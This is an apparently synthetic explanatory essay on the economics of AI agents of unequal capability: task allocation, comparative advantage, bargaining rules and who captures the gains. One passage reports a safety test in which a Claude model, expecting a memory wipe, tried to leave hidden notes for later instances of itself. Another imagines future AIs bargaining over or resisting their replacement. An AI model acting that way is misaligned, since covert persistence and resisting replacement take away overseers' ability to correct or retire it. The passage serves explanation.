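# Bargaining and coalitions among AI agents of unequal capability in a partly automated economy

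## Who are the agents, and what makes one more capable than another?

An AI agent is a software system that takes a general instruction, works out the steps and carries them out with little supervision. It can search the web, write and run code, send messages and, if someone gives it the means, spend money. Economists have mostly studied AI as a tool that workers use. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) instead consider AI systems that enter markets and firms as buyers, negotiators and co-workers. It is unclear how far economic models built for people still apply in that setting. Their chapter, like the field, has more questions than results.

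The word "agent" can cover any person or AI system that can do work and make deals, for itself or for someone else. For example, an insurer might use a large, costly AI model to read its lost-luggage policy and plan how to treat each type of claim, including which receipts to ask for and which exclusions might apply. A small, cheap model then checks each claim against that plan, and a claims manager looks at the doubtful cases and approves the payments. The insurer's workforce now consists of humans, weaker AIs and stronger AIs. "Stronger" means only that one system does better than the other at most or all of the tasks in question, and which model is stronger may well change within a year.

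Something like this sorting already happens. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, found that its most capable model line, Opus, served 54% of sessions in its programming agent, Claude Code, but only 10% of conversations in its chat and Cowork products. (Those figures don't tell us whether users picked the model task by task or simply took what their subscription offered.)

### Four meanings of "more capable"

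Strictly speaking, an agent's capability is how much of each kind of work it can do in a given time at a given quality. In everyday use, "more capable" also refers to the agent's cost and how many copies of it can exist, and treating these as the same thing causes a lot of confusion.

Agents differ most obviously in quality, which *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) divides into core intelligence (knowledge and reasoning), speed, reliability, the ability to use outside software, and disposition. An aggressive disposition helps an agent that haggles but hurts one that answers complaints. The paper stresses that these parts can vary separately, so a model can reason better than its rival and still be worse at handling claims because it can't access the claims database.

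An agent's speed depends on its hardware as well as its model, so the same AI can run faster for one customer than for another who pays for less computing power.

Another factor is running cost, which is what one more task costs. Providers bill by the token, a fragment of text a little shorter than a word, and stronger models usually charge more per token. Demanding work also uses more tokens. In Anthropic's data, a typical conversation about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as one from the worst-paid third. But token use varies widely between occupations. Pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens as statistical assistants' tasks, though pharmacists earn nearly three times as much.

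Finally, a model can be copied with almost no time or money, whereas training a second claims manager takes years. For this reason, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect the supply of AI agents to be virtually unconstrained. But they add that every copy still needs computing power to run, and if an agent does better work with more of it, the price of a good agent could rise with the stakes of the job.

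Distinguishing these four shows how a weaker AI can be the better buy. In an invented example, the stronger model costs $0.40 per claim and decides 1% of claims wrongly, while the weaker one costs $0.02 and decides 4% wrongly. The full cost of a claim is the running cost plus the error rate times the cost of a mistake.

| Who checks the claim | Running cost | Error rate | Full cost if a mistake costs $5 | Full cost if a mistake costs $50 |
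|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | $0.40 | 1% | $0.45 | $0.90 |
| Weaker model | $0.02 | 4% | $0.22 | $2.02 |
| Three weaker models, majority vote, independent errors | $0.06 | about 0.5% | $0.08 | $0.29 |

For small claims, the insurer should buy the weaker model, even though it makes more mistakes. The stronger model costs $0.38 more to run and has an error rate 0.03 lower, so it saves money only when a mistake costs more than about $12.70 ($0.38 / 0.03).

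The bottom row, where three weak models beat one strong model, is partly too optimistic because it assumes that the weak models make their mistakes independently. Three copies of one model may well make the *same* mistakes, and in the worst case the vote leaves the error rate at 4% and triples the cost. This is why the experiments that Sharp and colleagues review have mixed results. Several limited agents can outperform a more advanced one, particularly when they draw on different models, tools or roles, but the returns to adding near-identical agents can fall sharply. Being easy to copy is therefore less of an advantage than it first appears when the difficulty lies in judgment and the copies share a blind spot.

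When the stronger agent is better at every task, the division of tasks should depend on comparative advantage. Each task should go to the agent that gives up the least other output by doing it.

### Who gets the money

The insurer pays the model's provider for the tokens and keeps whatever it saves on claims handling, and the models receive nothing. This is the normal arrangement today. An AI agent acts for a principal, the person or firm that deploys it and receives what it earns. As Shahidi and colleagues point out, AI agents also get no satisfaction from pay, so a bonus can't make them try harder.

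An agent's principal isn't always obvious. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish a "bring-your-own" agent, which a shopper takes from site to site, from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which the shop lends to its customers. Both might find a customer the same gas grill, but the shop's agent may also steer the customer toward the grill that earns the shop most, in which case the shop takes part of the gain the customer expected. We therefore can't tell who won a deal between two AI agents without knowing who provided each agent and who instructed it.

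An agent with no income may still fail to serve its principal faithfully. Hadfield and Koh compare the problem to an incomplete contract, because a designer can't write down in advance everything the system should and shouldn't do. As a result, nobody can be sure what a trained model is really pursuing. An agent trained to maximise the number of customers served, for example, may serve them badly. Its principal then loses, but the agent gains nothing it could spend or save.

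What would it take for an AI to count as a party in its own right? Two things, probably, and they are separable.

Hadfield and Koh collect mixed evidence on whether AI agents have lasting goals. In some experiments, language models choose much as economic theory says a rational agent would, weighing outcomes by their value and probability. Other researchers dispute that models have stable preferences at all. Hadfield and Koh also cite a safety test in which a Claude model, expecting its memory to be wiped, tried to leave hidden notes for later instances of itself. This behaviour hints at lasting goals, but it falls well short of showing that an agent would plan for its own income next year.

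The other is the ability to hold money. No general system exists yet for identifying and registering AI agents, and Hadfield and Koh set out two ways to build one. The law could tie every agent to a registered person or firm who is responsible for what it does. Or it could treat agents somewhat like corporations, able to sue and be sued in their own name, which would require each agent to control assets that a court could seize. Hadfield and Koh consider this second option for the sake of accountability, not the AI's welfare. An AI with a bank account might still be working entirely for someone else, just as a corporation has its own account but its profits go to shareholders.

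Today, when a firm swaps one model for another, the old model's provider loses a customer, but the model itself loses no income. An AI agent with its own goals and money would have something to lose, and so a reason to bargain over its replacement or resist it. It could also turn down a bad offer and live on its savings while it waited for a better one.

A tendency to multiply might matter on its own. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economists Ely and Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for people or copies of themselves. If buyers can't reliably tell the fast-copying machines from the others, the fast copiers take over and human consumption falls to zero. The model economy is very stylised, and the result doesn't require the machines to want anything.

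Today, a sentence such as "the stronger AI gains by hiring the weaker one" is shorthand for saying that some person or company gains. Read literally, it is a claim about possible future agents.

### The vocabulary of a deal

A few terms from economics and bargaining theory apply to both kinds of agent. The insurer example, again with invented numbers, illustrates most of them.

Suppose the insurer would make $100 a day from its luggage business using clerks alone, and the provider could rent the same computing time to somebody else for $30. These amounts are their **fallbacks**, what each gets if there is no deal. If they work together, the business makes $180 a day before any payment between them. The **surplus** is the amount they make together beyond the sum of their fallbacks, which here is $50. Any fee between $30 and $80 a day leaves neither side worse off than its fallback. The fee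 within that range depends on bargaining power, which is anything that raises an agent's share, such as patience or a good alternative buyer.

A **coalition** is a group of agents who act or bargain as one. Clerks in a union are a coalition, and so are five small insurers who negotiate a single contract with the provider and will all reject it if they dislike the price.

The **marginal product** of an agent's work is the extra output from one more unit of it. If another hour of the manager's time gets twelve more claims approved, and each is worth $2 to the insurer, that hour's marginal product is $24. This figure depends on the whole arrangement as much as on the manager. If no checked claims are waiting, the same manager's extra hour adds nothing.

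Two groups are **substitutes** if adding more of one lowers the value of the other's work, and **complements** if adding more of one raises it. The cheap model is a substitute for the clerk who used to check receipts, but a complement to the manager, who now has more claims to approve. If a better model later learns to approve claims as well, it may become a substitute for the manager too.

Anthropic's staffing offers a rough parallel. According to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, junior employees' share of technical hires at the company fell from 27% to 9% after early 2025, while hiring managers began to give more weight to autonomy and judgment. We would expect this if Claude substitutes for junior engineers and complements senior ones. But the company tripled in size in a year and builds the technology itself, and only about a third of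 its machine-learning managers said in April that they were hiring less because of AI. The researchers also warn that many of Anthropic's practices won't carry over to the wider economy.

### How much work AI does now

The broadest measure of AI use by US businesses is the Census Bureau's survey, which runs every two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of those data by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that 17.3% of all US businesses used AI in November 2025 and 24.6% did in the survey that ran from September 21 to October 4, 2026. The share is much higher among large firms. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the blogger Simon Willison (2026) averaged the six surveys up to the October 22 release and got 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees.

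Other surveys report far higher AI use. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms were using AI. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small businesses in August 2026 and found that 86% were using it, as reported in The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), but people who sign up for a business course are not a random sample of small-business owners. The wording of the question also matters. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. It then broadened the question to any business function, so the older figures aren't comparable with the new ones. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* adds that employees asked about their own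 habits may report more use than managers asked about the firm.

All of these figures are counts of firms, so a firm where someone asks a chatbot for a slogan counts the same as one that has handed its claims department over to AI. The first kind seems much more common. Only 18% of the AI users in the Goldman Sachs survey had adopted agentic AI, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026), and 84% reported no change in their workforce. Nine in ten of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed saw no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to cut jobs at their firms by 0.7% over the next three. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, who described few layoffs but reduced hiring, which a count of layoffs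 would miss.

Anthropic is again at the far end of the range. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) calculated that by August the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. People had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. The ratio doesn't mean that AI did six-sevenths of the company's work, though, because an agent and a person don't do the same amount of work in an hour.

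## When does a stronger agent gain by hiring a weaker one?

An agent that is better at everything still has limited time, so it may gain by paying a weaker agent to do some tasks and using the time saved for others. People often use this principle, called comparative advantage, to argue that humans will keep their jobs however good AI becomes. The principle is sound, but it depends on the stronger agent's time being limited, which may well not be true of AI.

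### A worked example

Suppose that a stronger AI runs on one chip and can make either 10 product designs or 20 safety checks in an hour. A weaker AI runs on hardware of its own and can make either 1 design or 10 checks. (The numbers are invented.)

| Agent | Designs per hour | Checks per hour | What one check costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger AI | 10 | 20 | 0.5 design |
| Weaker AI | 1 | 10 | 0.1 design |

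The stronger AI is better at both designing and checking, but it gives up half a design for each check it makes, while the weaker AI gives up only a tenth. Both therefore gain if the stronger AI gives the weaker one between 0.1 and 0.5 of a design for each check.

Say the price is 0.3 designs per check and the stronger AI's owner needs 10 checks an hour. Without a deal, the stronger AI spends half the hour on checks and makes 5 designs in the other half, and the weaker AI makes 1 design. With a deal, the weaker AI does the checks and the stronger AI makes 10 designs. The stronger AI's owner pays 3 of them for the checks and keeps 7. The weaker AI's owner ends up with 3 designs instead of 1. The surplus is 4 designs an hour, and this price happens to split it equally.

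Today these gains go to the two owners, but the arithmetic would be the same for future agents that kept what they earned.

The reasoning goes back to the English economist David Ricardo's *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), where the traders are countries. In the chapter *On Foreign Trade*, England needs 100 men working for a year to make a certain amount of cloth, and 120 to make a certain amount of wine. Portugal could make the same wine with 80 men and the same cloth with 90. Portugal is better at both, but if it trades its wine for England's cloth, it saves the labour of 10 men and England saves the labour of 20.

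Ricardo also recognized that his argument depends on capital and workers not moving freely between countries. Within one country, they move to wherever they produce most, so nobody would exchange the work of 100 Englishmen for the work of 80 other Englishmen. If English capital and workers could move to Portugal as easily as from London to Yorkshire, he wrote, consumers in both countries and English capitalists would be better off with Portugal making both the wine and the cloth.

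### When both agents can run on the same chips

The owner of a chip can often switch it from a weaker model to a stronger one. Suppose the weaker AI's chip runs the stronger model as well as the stronger AI's own chip does. An hour on that chip then yields 20 checks instead of 10, so its owner loads the stronger model and switches the weaker one off.

The weaker AI still gives up only a tenth of a design per check, so it still has a comparative advantage in checking. But it no longer gets any work, because the owner is now choosing which model to run on a chip, and the stronger model gets more out of that chip on every task.

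The weaker AI can still be worth hiring if it is small. If it needs only a fifth of a chip, five copies fit on one chip and together make 50 checks an hour.

| What runs on one chip | Designs per hour | Checks per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger AI | 10 | 20 |
| Weaker AI that needs the whole chip | 1 | 10 |
| Five copies of a weaker AI that needs a fifth of a chip | 5 | 50 |

The small model now keeps the checking, and the stronger one does the designing. The break-even point is half a chip, where two copies make exactly as many checks as the stronger AI. So once owners can make either agent from a shared resource, the output per unit of that resource decides which agent gets the task. (If several resources are scarce, such as chips and electricity, it's the output per dollar spent on all of them.)

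The weaker AI's owner doesn't lose from this. At 0.3 design per check, the hardware earned 3 designs an hour running the weaker model and earns 6 running the stronger one, although the price would probably fall as checks became more plentiful. A future AI that owned its hardware could similarly rent the chip to the stronger model for most of the day and support itself with the rent, but an AI that owned nothing would not be running.

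A model that loses its chip cannot move to where the work has gone, whereas Ricardo's English weavers could have moved to Portugal and kept earning a wage.

A human brain can't run an AI, so in one way a person is like the weaker AI with its own hardware. But people need land, food and energy to stay alive, and data centres also use land and energy. Much of the dispute about the future of human work is about which of these facts matters more.

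### Humans and horses

In his widely discussed *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) argues that most people could still have good jobs even if AI becomes better than them at every task.

Smith imagines that a unit of computing power can provide an hour of medical care worth $1,000, while a human doctor's hour is worth $200. But the same computing power could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. Using it for medicine would give up $1,000 of value, so the AI does the engineering and the human doctor sees the patient, even though the AI is five times better at medicine.

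The limited supply of computing power protects the doctor, because AI needs it and human brains don't. Smith disagrees with the common reply that computing power will become so cheap that this limit stops mattering. More AI makes society richer, and a richer society finds more valuable uses for AI, so diverting AI to medicine means giving up more and more value elsewhere.

This step is doubtful, because it needs valuable new uses for computing power to appear at least as fast as new chips do. If the next-best use of that unit of computing power were worth only $50, patients could get the $1,000 appointment for about $50, and the human doctor couldn't win them back even by working for free. In a related result, *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), a theoretical paper on what stays scarce when AI makes production cheap, shows that a fixed stock of computing power earns its owners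 a scarcity premium only while demand keeps pressing against what the chips can process. So although "there will always be a finite amount" of computing power, that alone doesn't support Smith's conclusion.

Comparative advantage also determines only who does which task, not whether the pay covers rent and groceries. No employer will pay a person more than the computing power to do the same job would cost. Smith himself points to a model by the economists Korinek and Suh in which human wages fall suddenly when machines take over the last task that only people could do. Wages in that model don't fall to zero, but a wage well above zero can still be too low to live on.

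Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but most of them still lost their work to engines. Smith's explanation is that horses needed scarce resources that had other uses. The main ones were urban land for stables and the human time it took to look after the animals, both of which became more profitable in other uses. Feed mattered less because calories were getting cheaper. There may always have been some wage at which a horse could find work, but its owner wouldn't keep it if that wage didn't cover the cost of the stable.

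Long before the car, the same calculation favored horses over men. Ricardo describes a farmer with 100 men who would get more produce by giving the food of 50 of them to horses. He makes the swap because it is profitable, and the men are worse off unless his income grows enough to employ them too, perhaps in manufacturing or as servants. The men and horses compete for food as the two AIs compete for the chip.

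For humans and AI, the shared resource might be energy. Smith concedes that if people could turn energy into computing power without any other bottleneck, the owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until ordinary people couldn't afford fuel or even food. He gives two reasons to think this won't happen. Chips are very hard to make, and the cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years while energy prices haven't changed much, so something other than energy must be the main limit on computing power. He also expects governments to step in before people starve.

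*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith by the blogger Steve Newman, objects that the second reason isn't an economic argument, because it replaces "people will always find work" with "we won't let people starve", which may be true but depends on politics. Newman seems right, and Smith's later framing is close to his. When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that he had claimed only that people *could* keep good jobs, provided that something limits AI without limiting humans. He wrote that the real danger is AI taking too much of the land and energy, and he favoured some legal limit on what data centres may use.

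Newman adds that people and AI compete for the resources they use at work, as well as those that keep them running. Most jobs use up something valuable, and employers would rather give it to whoever produces more with it. Suppose an operating theatre costs $3,000 an hour, and a human surgeon performs one operation an hour while an AI surgeon performs two. Even if the human works for free, an operation costs the hospital $3,000. With the AI, it costs $1,500 plus half an hour of computing, so the AI is cheaper unless its computing costs more than $3,000 an hour. Smith could answer that it would cost that much because such a capable AI would be more valuable in other work, but that again depends on how scarce computing power is. Newman also expects the AI to make fewer mistakes, and many patients wouldn't accept a riskier operation for a modest discount.

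Another reading of the horse story focuses on ownership. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, argued that comparative advantage gave Europeans no reason to leave Native Americans their land, since Europeans might gain more from the land than from trade. Likewise, a superintelligence might gain more from using a patch of sunlight itself than from leaving it to people and trading with them. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* replies that Ricardo's theory doesn't apply to these cases, rather than failing in them. Under the theory, both sides do better than they would alone, so each side has to be able to refuse and be left alone. Portugal could refuse to trade and make its own cloth, but horses never agreed to any trade, and their alternative was slaughter.

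The two readings are compatible. The horse's owner compared what the stable and the hay would earn in other uses, and the horse had no claim on either. Many people own land, houses or shares, and they would gain if AI made these more valuable, just as the owner of the weaker AI's hardware did. People who rent their homes and live on wages would pay the higher prices without sharing in the gain. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* argues that rents may explode or little may change, depending on demand, capacity and who owns the scarce things. The horse analogy therefore best fits people who have only their work to sell, though it would fit everyone else too if stronger agents could take what they wanted without paying.

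### What it costs to hand work over

The analysis so far leaves out the effort of handing work to another agent. The hiring agent has to explain the task, check the result and perhaps haggle over the price. Newman expects an AI to finish many jobs in less time than it would take to explain them to a person.

In the worked example, the stronger AI needs 3 minutes to make a check. Hiring the weaker AI creates a surplus of 0.4 design per check, which is as much as the stronger AI makes in 2.4 minutes. If briefing the weaker AI and reviewing its work take longer than that, no price leaves both sides better off. This limit does not come from sharing chips and would apply even if the weaker AI's hardware had no other use. The limit also falls as the stronger AI gets faster. If the stronger AI doubled its speed at both tasks, each minute of its time would be worth twice as many designs, and the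 deal would have to take less than 1.2 minutes of its time.

Costs of this kind can take work away from an agent that is better at it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps, each done by a person or an AI. If an AI does several steps in a row, a person needs to check only the last one. Adding a step to such a chain therefore requires no extra checking and only makes the whole chain somewhat less likely to succeed.

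A data analyst has to run an analysis and then write a report on it. The analysis takes her 10 minutes by hand. The AI gets it right 80% of the time and each attempt takes her 9 minutes to check, so getting a correct analysis from the AI would take her about 11 minutes on average. If the analysis were the only task, she should do it herself. But suppose the AI already writes the report, gets it right 90% of the time, and each attempt takes her 15 minutes to check.

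| Who does what | Average human time |
|---|---|
| Analyst runs the analysis, AI writes the report | 10 + 15 / 0.9 = about 27 minutes |
| AI does both, analyst checks only the report | 15 / (0.8 × 0.9) = about 21 minutes |

She now saves 6 minutes by giving up a step she does better. These numbers are invented too, on the assumption that checking the report also catches mistakes in the analysis. So small improvements in AI may change nothing for a while, then shift a whole block of steps at once when a longer chain becomes reliable enough.

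Demirer and colleagues looked for this pattern by combining data on which tasks people give to Claude with data on the order of steps in many kinds of work. The steps that AI performs come in consecutive blocks far more often than they would by chance. AI is also more likely to perform similar steps in workflows where it performs the neighbouring ones. They used a language model to work out the order of tasks in one of their two datasets, but the results also hold in the other, where working groups of practitioners had documented the order. This evidence is consistent with chaining but doesn't prove it, because neighbouring steps may also go to AI together if they use the same files or software.

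Coordination can also help weaker agents. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) of Google DeepMind describe a small invented economy of coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers, who score the reverse. A firm needs both skills, and weakness in either lowers its output. A coder or writer alone has an overall competence of only 1.8, while a team with equal numbers of each reaches 5. An AI with a competence of 3 would outperform any of these people alone but not the team. Adding copies of the same AI wouldn't help it match the team, because they all have the same strengths and weaknesses.

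The model has two more workers, called coordinators, who score only 1 at both coding and writing but are very good at helping others work together. On a solo test, a coordinator is the weakest worker in the economy, and she would earn 0.70 working alone. In a team of seven she earns 2.41 because she raises the output of the other six, and the firm still gains by hiring her.

How long that lasts depends on how well AIs coordinate with each other. In the model, human firms eventually stop growing because each extra worker takes up more of the others' attention. If AIs passed a certain threshold of coordination, output per agent would keep rising with the size of the firm, and large firms made up mostly of AIs could suddenly outcompete human ones. Imas and colleagues think today's systems are still below the threshold. They cite tests from 2025 in which groups of AI agents failed at 41% to 87%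 of tasks, and others in which adding agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39% to 70%. These results are old for this field, and the paper doesn't estimate when AIs might cross the threshold. Copies of one AI could also have advantages over human colleagues, such as handing over their complete working state instead of a summary.

### Could a superintelligence be useless to everyone else?

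The arguments so far all allow prices to adjust until both sides want to trade. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in which prices can't adjust this way, and reaches a far bleaker result.

The model tracks how money moves between two agents. Agent A spends a share p of its money on agent B's products and the rest on its own, and that remainder stays with A. Agent B likewise spends a share q of its money on A's products and keeps the rest by buying its own. A gets a utility (benefit) of a from each dollar it spends on itself and b from each dollar it spends on B. B gets d from each dollar it spends on itself and c from each dollar it spends on A. Both agents keep their shares fixed forever and care only about their long-run average utility.

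An agent that buys a lot and sells little gradually runs out of money. In the long run, A holds q / (p + q) of all the money, and its utility per round is

V(A) = q × [p × b + (1 − p) × a] / (p + q).

The bracketed term is what A gets per dollar, and the rest is how much money A has to spend. Buying from B raises what A gets per dollar but leaves A with less money to spend.

Suppose B spends everything on A, so that q = 1. If A buys nothing from B, it ends up with all the money. If A spends everything on B, it ends up with half. Buying therefore makes sense only if it at least doubles what A gets per dollar, which means that b must be at least 2a. If B spends less on A, A needs an even larger gain. The same holds for B, so the two agents trade in equilibrium only if each at least doubles its utility per dollar by buying from the other. (An equilibrium is a situation in which neither agent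 can do better by changing only its own spending.)

Now let a = d = 1 and b = c = 3, so that each agent gets three times as much from the other's products as from its own, and let each agent start with half the money. This gives three equilibria.

| Share each spends on the other | Utility per dollar | Share of the money each holds | Utility per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Half | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
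| All | 3 | 1/2 | 1.5 |

Full trade gives each agent three times the payoff of no trade, but no trade is still an equilibrium. If B buys nothing, any money A spends on B never comes back. The middle equilibrium, where B spends exactly half its money on A, is fragile. A's payoff there is 1 whatever it does, but if B spends slightly more, A does best to spend everything on B.

The doubling rule is a result about free-riding. With b = c = 1.8, both agents would still gain from full trade, which would give each 0.9 instead of 0.5. But if B spends everything on A, A can get 1 by keeping its own money. B has the same incentive, so they don't trade.

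In a larger network, an agent may even pass over the seller offering the most utility per dollar and buy from one that sends money back. In an example from Cai and colleagues, one seller offers 9.8 units of utility per dollar and another offers 1, but the buyer should spend everything on the second because that seller spends far more on the buyer's products. The difference is tiny, though, at about 0.274 per round against 0.271.

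The paper's title comes from a theorem about two powerful AIs and two less capable humans. Every buyer gets more utility per dollar from either AI than from either human. An AI therefore never buys from a human, because it would get more by spending the same money on itself, and it would keep the money. Since the AIs never buy from the humans, any money a human spent on an AI would never return to the humans, so they stop buying from the AIs too. Each pair trades only within itself, and the humans get nothing from the AIs.

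The proof works only because the utility per dollar is fixed. In reality it depends on the price, which a weaker seller can cut. If a design in the worked example is worth $1, a check costs the stronger AI's owner 50 cents to make in-house. If the weaker AI charges 60 cents, the owner gets more for each dollar in-house and buys nothing, as in the theorem. If the price falls to 30 cents, the owner buys, and the money goes back to the weaker side, which can afford designs again. The model excludes this price cut by assumption. It also has no distinct goods with different opportunity costs, which are the basis of comparative advantage. The paper leaves different types of products to future work.

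In *On Foreign Trade*, Ricardo describes what happens when money flows out of one country into another. In his example, English cloth costs £45 in England and £50 in Portugal, and Portugal can no longer sell its wine in return, so it has to pay in money. As money leaves Portugal, all prices fall there and rise in England. Cloth drops to £48 or £49 in Portugal and climbs to £46 or £47 in England, until shipping it is barely profitable and the outflow stops, long before Portugal runs out of money.

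The theorem also assumes that the powerful agents spend money only on themselves and each other. Today's AIs have no money. The firms that sell their services pay employees, shareholders, landlords and power companies, so much of what people spend on AI returns to people. The worry therefore applies mainly to future AIs with their own income, and even then only if buyers consider only the very long run. Someone who needs a diagnosis this week, for example, may reasonably buy it even though the money won't come back.

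Falling prices can keep trade going without making it a good deal for the weaker side. Ricardo warned that a country that refused to use machines while its rivals adopted them would have to cut its prices until it was giving two days' labour for goods that took one day to make abroad. Prices also can't fall without limit. If the weaker AI, or a person doing the same work, needs $4 an hour to keep going and does 10 checks an hour, it has to charge at least 40 cents per check. Once the stronger AI can do a check for 30 cents, the weaker agent can't both win the work and cover its upkeep.

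## What decides how the gains are split?

An article on the economics website Econlib points out that comparative advantage can show that two agents would gain from a deal, but not how they will divide the gain. In the example with designs and safety checks, any price between 0.1 and 0.5 designs per check left both owners better off, and the price of 0.3 was only an assumption. The actual price depends mostly on what each side could get without the other, but economists disagree about how much a good alternative helps an agent who never uses it.

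### Fallback plus a share of the surplus

Suppose a stronger and a weaker agent make $100 a day together. Alone, the stronger one would make $70 and the weaker one $5, so the surplus is $25.

The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for such cases in 1950. Each side gets its fallback plus a share of the surplus, and if they bargain equally well, the shares are equal. The weaker agent therefore gets $5 + $12.50 = $17.50, and the stronger one gets $82.50.

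Formally, Nash's rule picks the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. If w is the weaker agent's pay, its gain is w − 5 and the stronger agent's gain is (100 − w) − 70. The rule maximises

(w − 5) × (30 − w),

which is largest when each gain is $12.50.

Nash measured gains in utility rather than money, so attitudes to risk also affect the split. Suppose the weaker agent badly needs the first few dollars, and its utility is the square root of its gain. It then has more reason to avoid a failed deal, and its pay drops to about $13.33. Losing one deal matters little to a company that makes millions of them, but it often matters a great deal to a person with one employer.

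If the stronger agent becomes able to automate the weaker one's task for $10 a day, its fallback rises from $70 to $90, the surplus shrinks to $5, and the weaker agent's pay falls to $7.50. The pay falls even though the stronger agent hasn't automated the task and the two still make $100 a day together. If the weaker agent is one of today's AIs, its owner bears the cut.

### When an unused alternative matters

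Economists who model wage negotiations have often used what each side could get elsewhere as the fallback in Nash's formula. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) links Nash's rule to two motives for reaching agreement, the harm from delay and the risk that talks break down. A later survey, *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), sets out the rival rule that comes from this work. An outside option, which an agent can get only by walking away, has no effect unless it beats what the agent would get by staying. If it does, the agent gets exactly its value and the other side keeps the rest.

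In the example, suppose neither agent earns anything while they negotiate and both are equally patient. Without outside options, they would split the $100 equally. But the stronger agent won't accept $50 when it could leave and make $70, so the weaker one has to give it $70 and keeps $30. The stronger agent can't get $75 by threatening to leave, because leaving would bring it only $70 and the weaker agent knows this. The $5 the weaker agent could make by leaving doesn't affect the split. Once the stronger agent can automate the task and make $90 alone, the weaker one's pay falls to $10.

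| What the stronger agent could make alone | Weaker agent's pay under Nash's rule | Weaker agent's pay under the outside-option rule |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | $32.50 | $50 |
| $70 | $17.50 | $30 |
| $90 | $7.50 | $10 |

Under Nash's rule, each extra dollar the stronger agent could make alone costs the weaker one 50 cents. Under the outside-option rule, it costs nothing until the stronger agent could make $50 alone, and a full dollar after that. If the outside-option rule holds, AI could improve for years without affecting a worker's pay, which could then fall twice as fast as under Nash's rule.

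The right rule depends on when an agent receives its fallback. In a strike, the survey recommends using what each side earns while the strike lasts. If the employer can keep selling by having an AI do the strikers' work, it earns its $90 during the dispute, and Nash's rule applies. If it can earn the $90 only by ending the talks for good and signing a long contract with an AI supplier, the $90 is an outside option. Nash's rule also fits when the main worry is that the talks will collapse for an unrelated reason and leave both sides with their fallbacks.

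An AI that a firm can rent by the hour is probably closer to the strike case than a robot that takes a year to install is. If so, the ease of switching AI on and off itself hurts the weaker side, because that side gets less under Nash's rule in all three rows of the table.

*An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) found that the outside-option rule predicted bargaining outcomes well compared with the usual practice of putting outside options into Nash's formula. But the rule is sensitive to small changes in procedure. It assumes that nobody can leave without first hearing the other side's offer. If an agent can leave as soon as the other side rejects its own offer, it can present that offer as final. Several outcomes are then possible in theory, depending on whether the other side believes it. The survey associates this version with "high tech" markets, in which people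 close binding deals quickly by telephone. AI agents that trade in seconds may well be in a similar position, and if so, neither column of the table is a safe prediction.

### Who can afford to wait

So far, the two agents have been equally patient. In 1982, the economist Ariel Rubinstein worked out what happens when they aren't. In his model, two agents take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money, with no limit on the number of rounds. Each round of delay makes the money worth less to them.

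Suppose agent A values a dollar next round at a cents on the dollar, written as a fraction, and agent B values it at b. Let x be the share A keeps when A makes the offer, and y the share B keeps when B makes it. A offers B just enough that B gains nothing by refusing and making its own offer a round later, and B does the same. This gives two equations:

1 − x = b × y and 1 − y = a × x.

Solving them gives

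x = (1 − b) / (1 − a × b).

If A loses 1% of the value with each round and B loses 10%, then a = 0.99 and b = 0.9. A keeps about 92% of the money if it makes the first offer and about 91% if B does. The prospect of delay reduces B's share even though they agree in the first round.

Waiting may also have a fixed cost each round, such as rent, and small differences in that cost then have an extreme effect. If waiting costs A one cent a round and costs B two cents, A gets everything when it makes the first offer, and all but one cent when B does. Real bargainers rarely know each other's costs so precisely, so this result shouldn't be taken literally, but it suggests that an agent with bills to pay is at a serious disadvantage against one without any.

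An idle AI agent costs its principal very little, because the same chips can do other work in the meantime, so the principal can hold out longer than a job-seeker with rent due at the end of the month. Thinking faster doesn't make an agent more patient. If offers follow each other almost instantly, the advantage of going first disappears, but the two sides' relative losses from a week's delay stay the same. Today's AI agents also have no patience of their own, so an agent whose user needs a flight by tonight is in a weak position however little it costs to run. A future AI that paid for its own hardware would have its own bills to pay while it waited.

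An agent could avoid the contest if it could make one offer and truly refuse to discuss it. Models in which only one side makes offers give that side all the bargaining power. According to the survey, it is doubtful that people can usually do this, because the other side can dismiss a "final offer" as a bluff. Software might make it easier, because a firm could give its purchasing agent a price limit that the agent has no authority to change, and show the seller the code.

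All these results assume that both sides reason perfectly, which leaves out skill at haggling, where AI models differ.

### Rivals and copies

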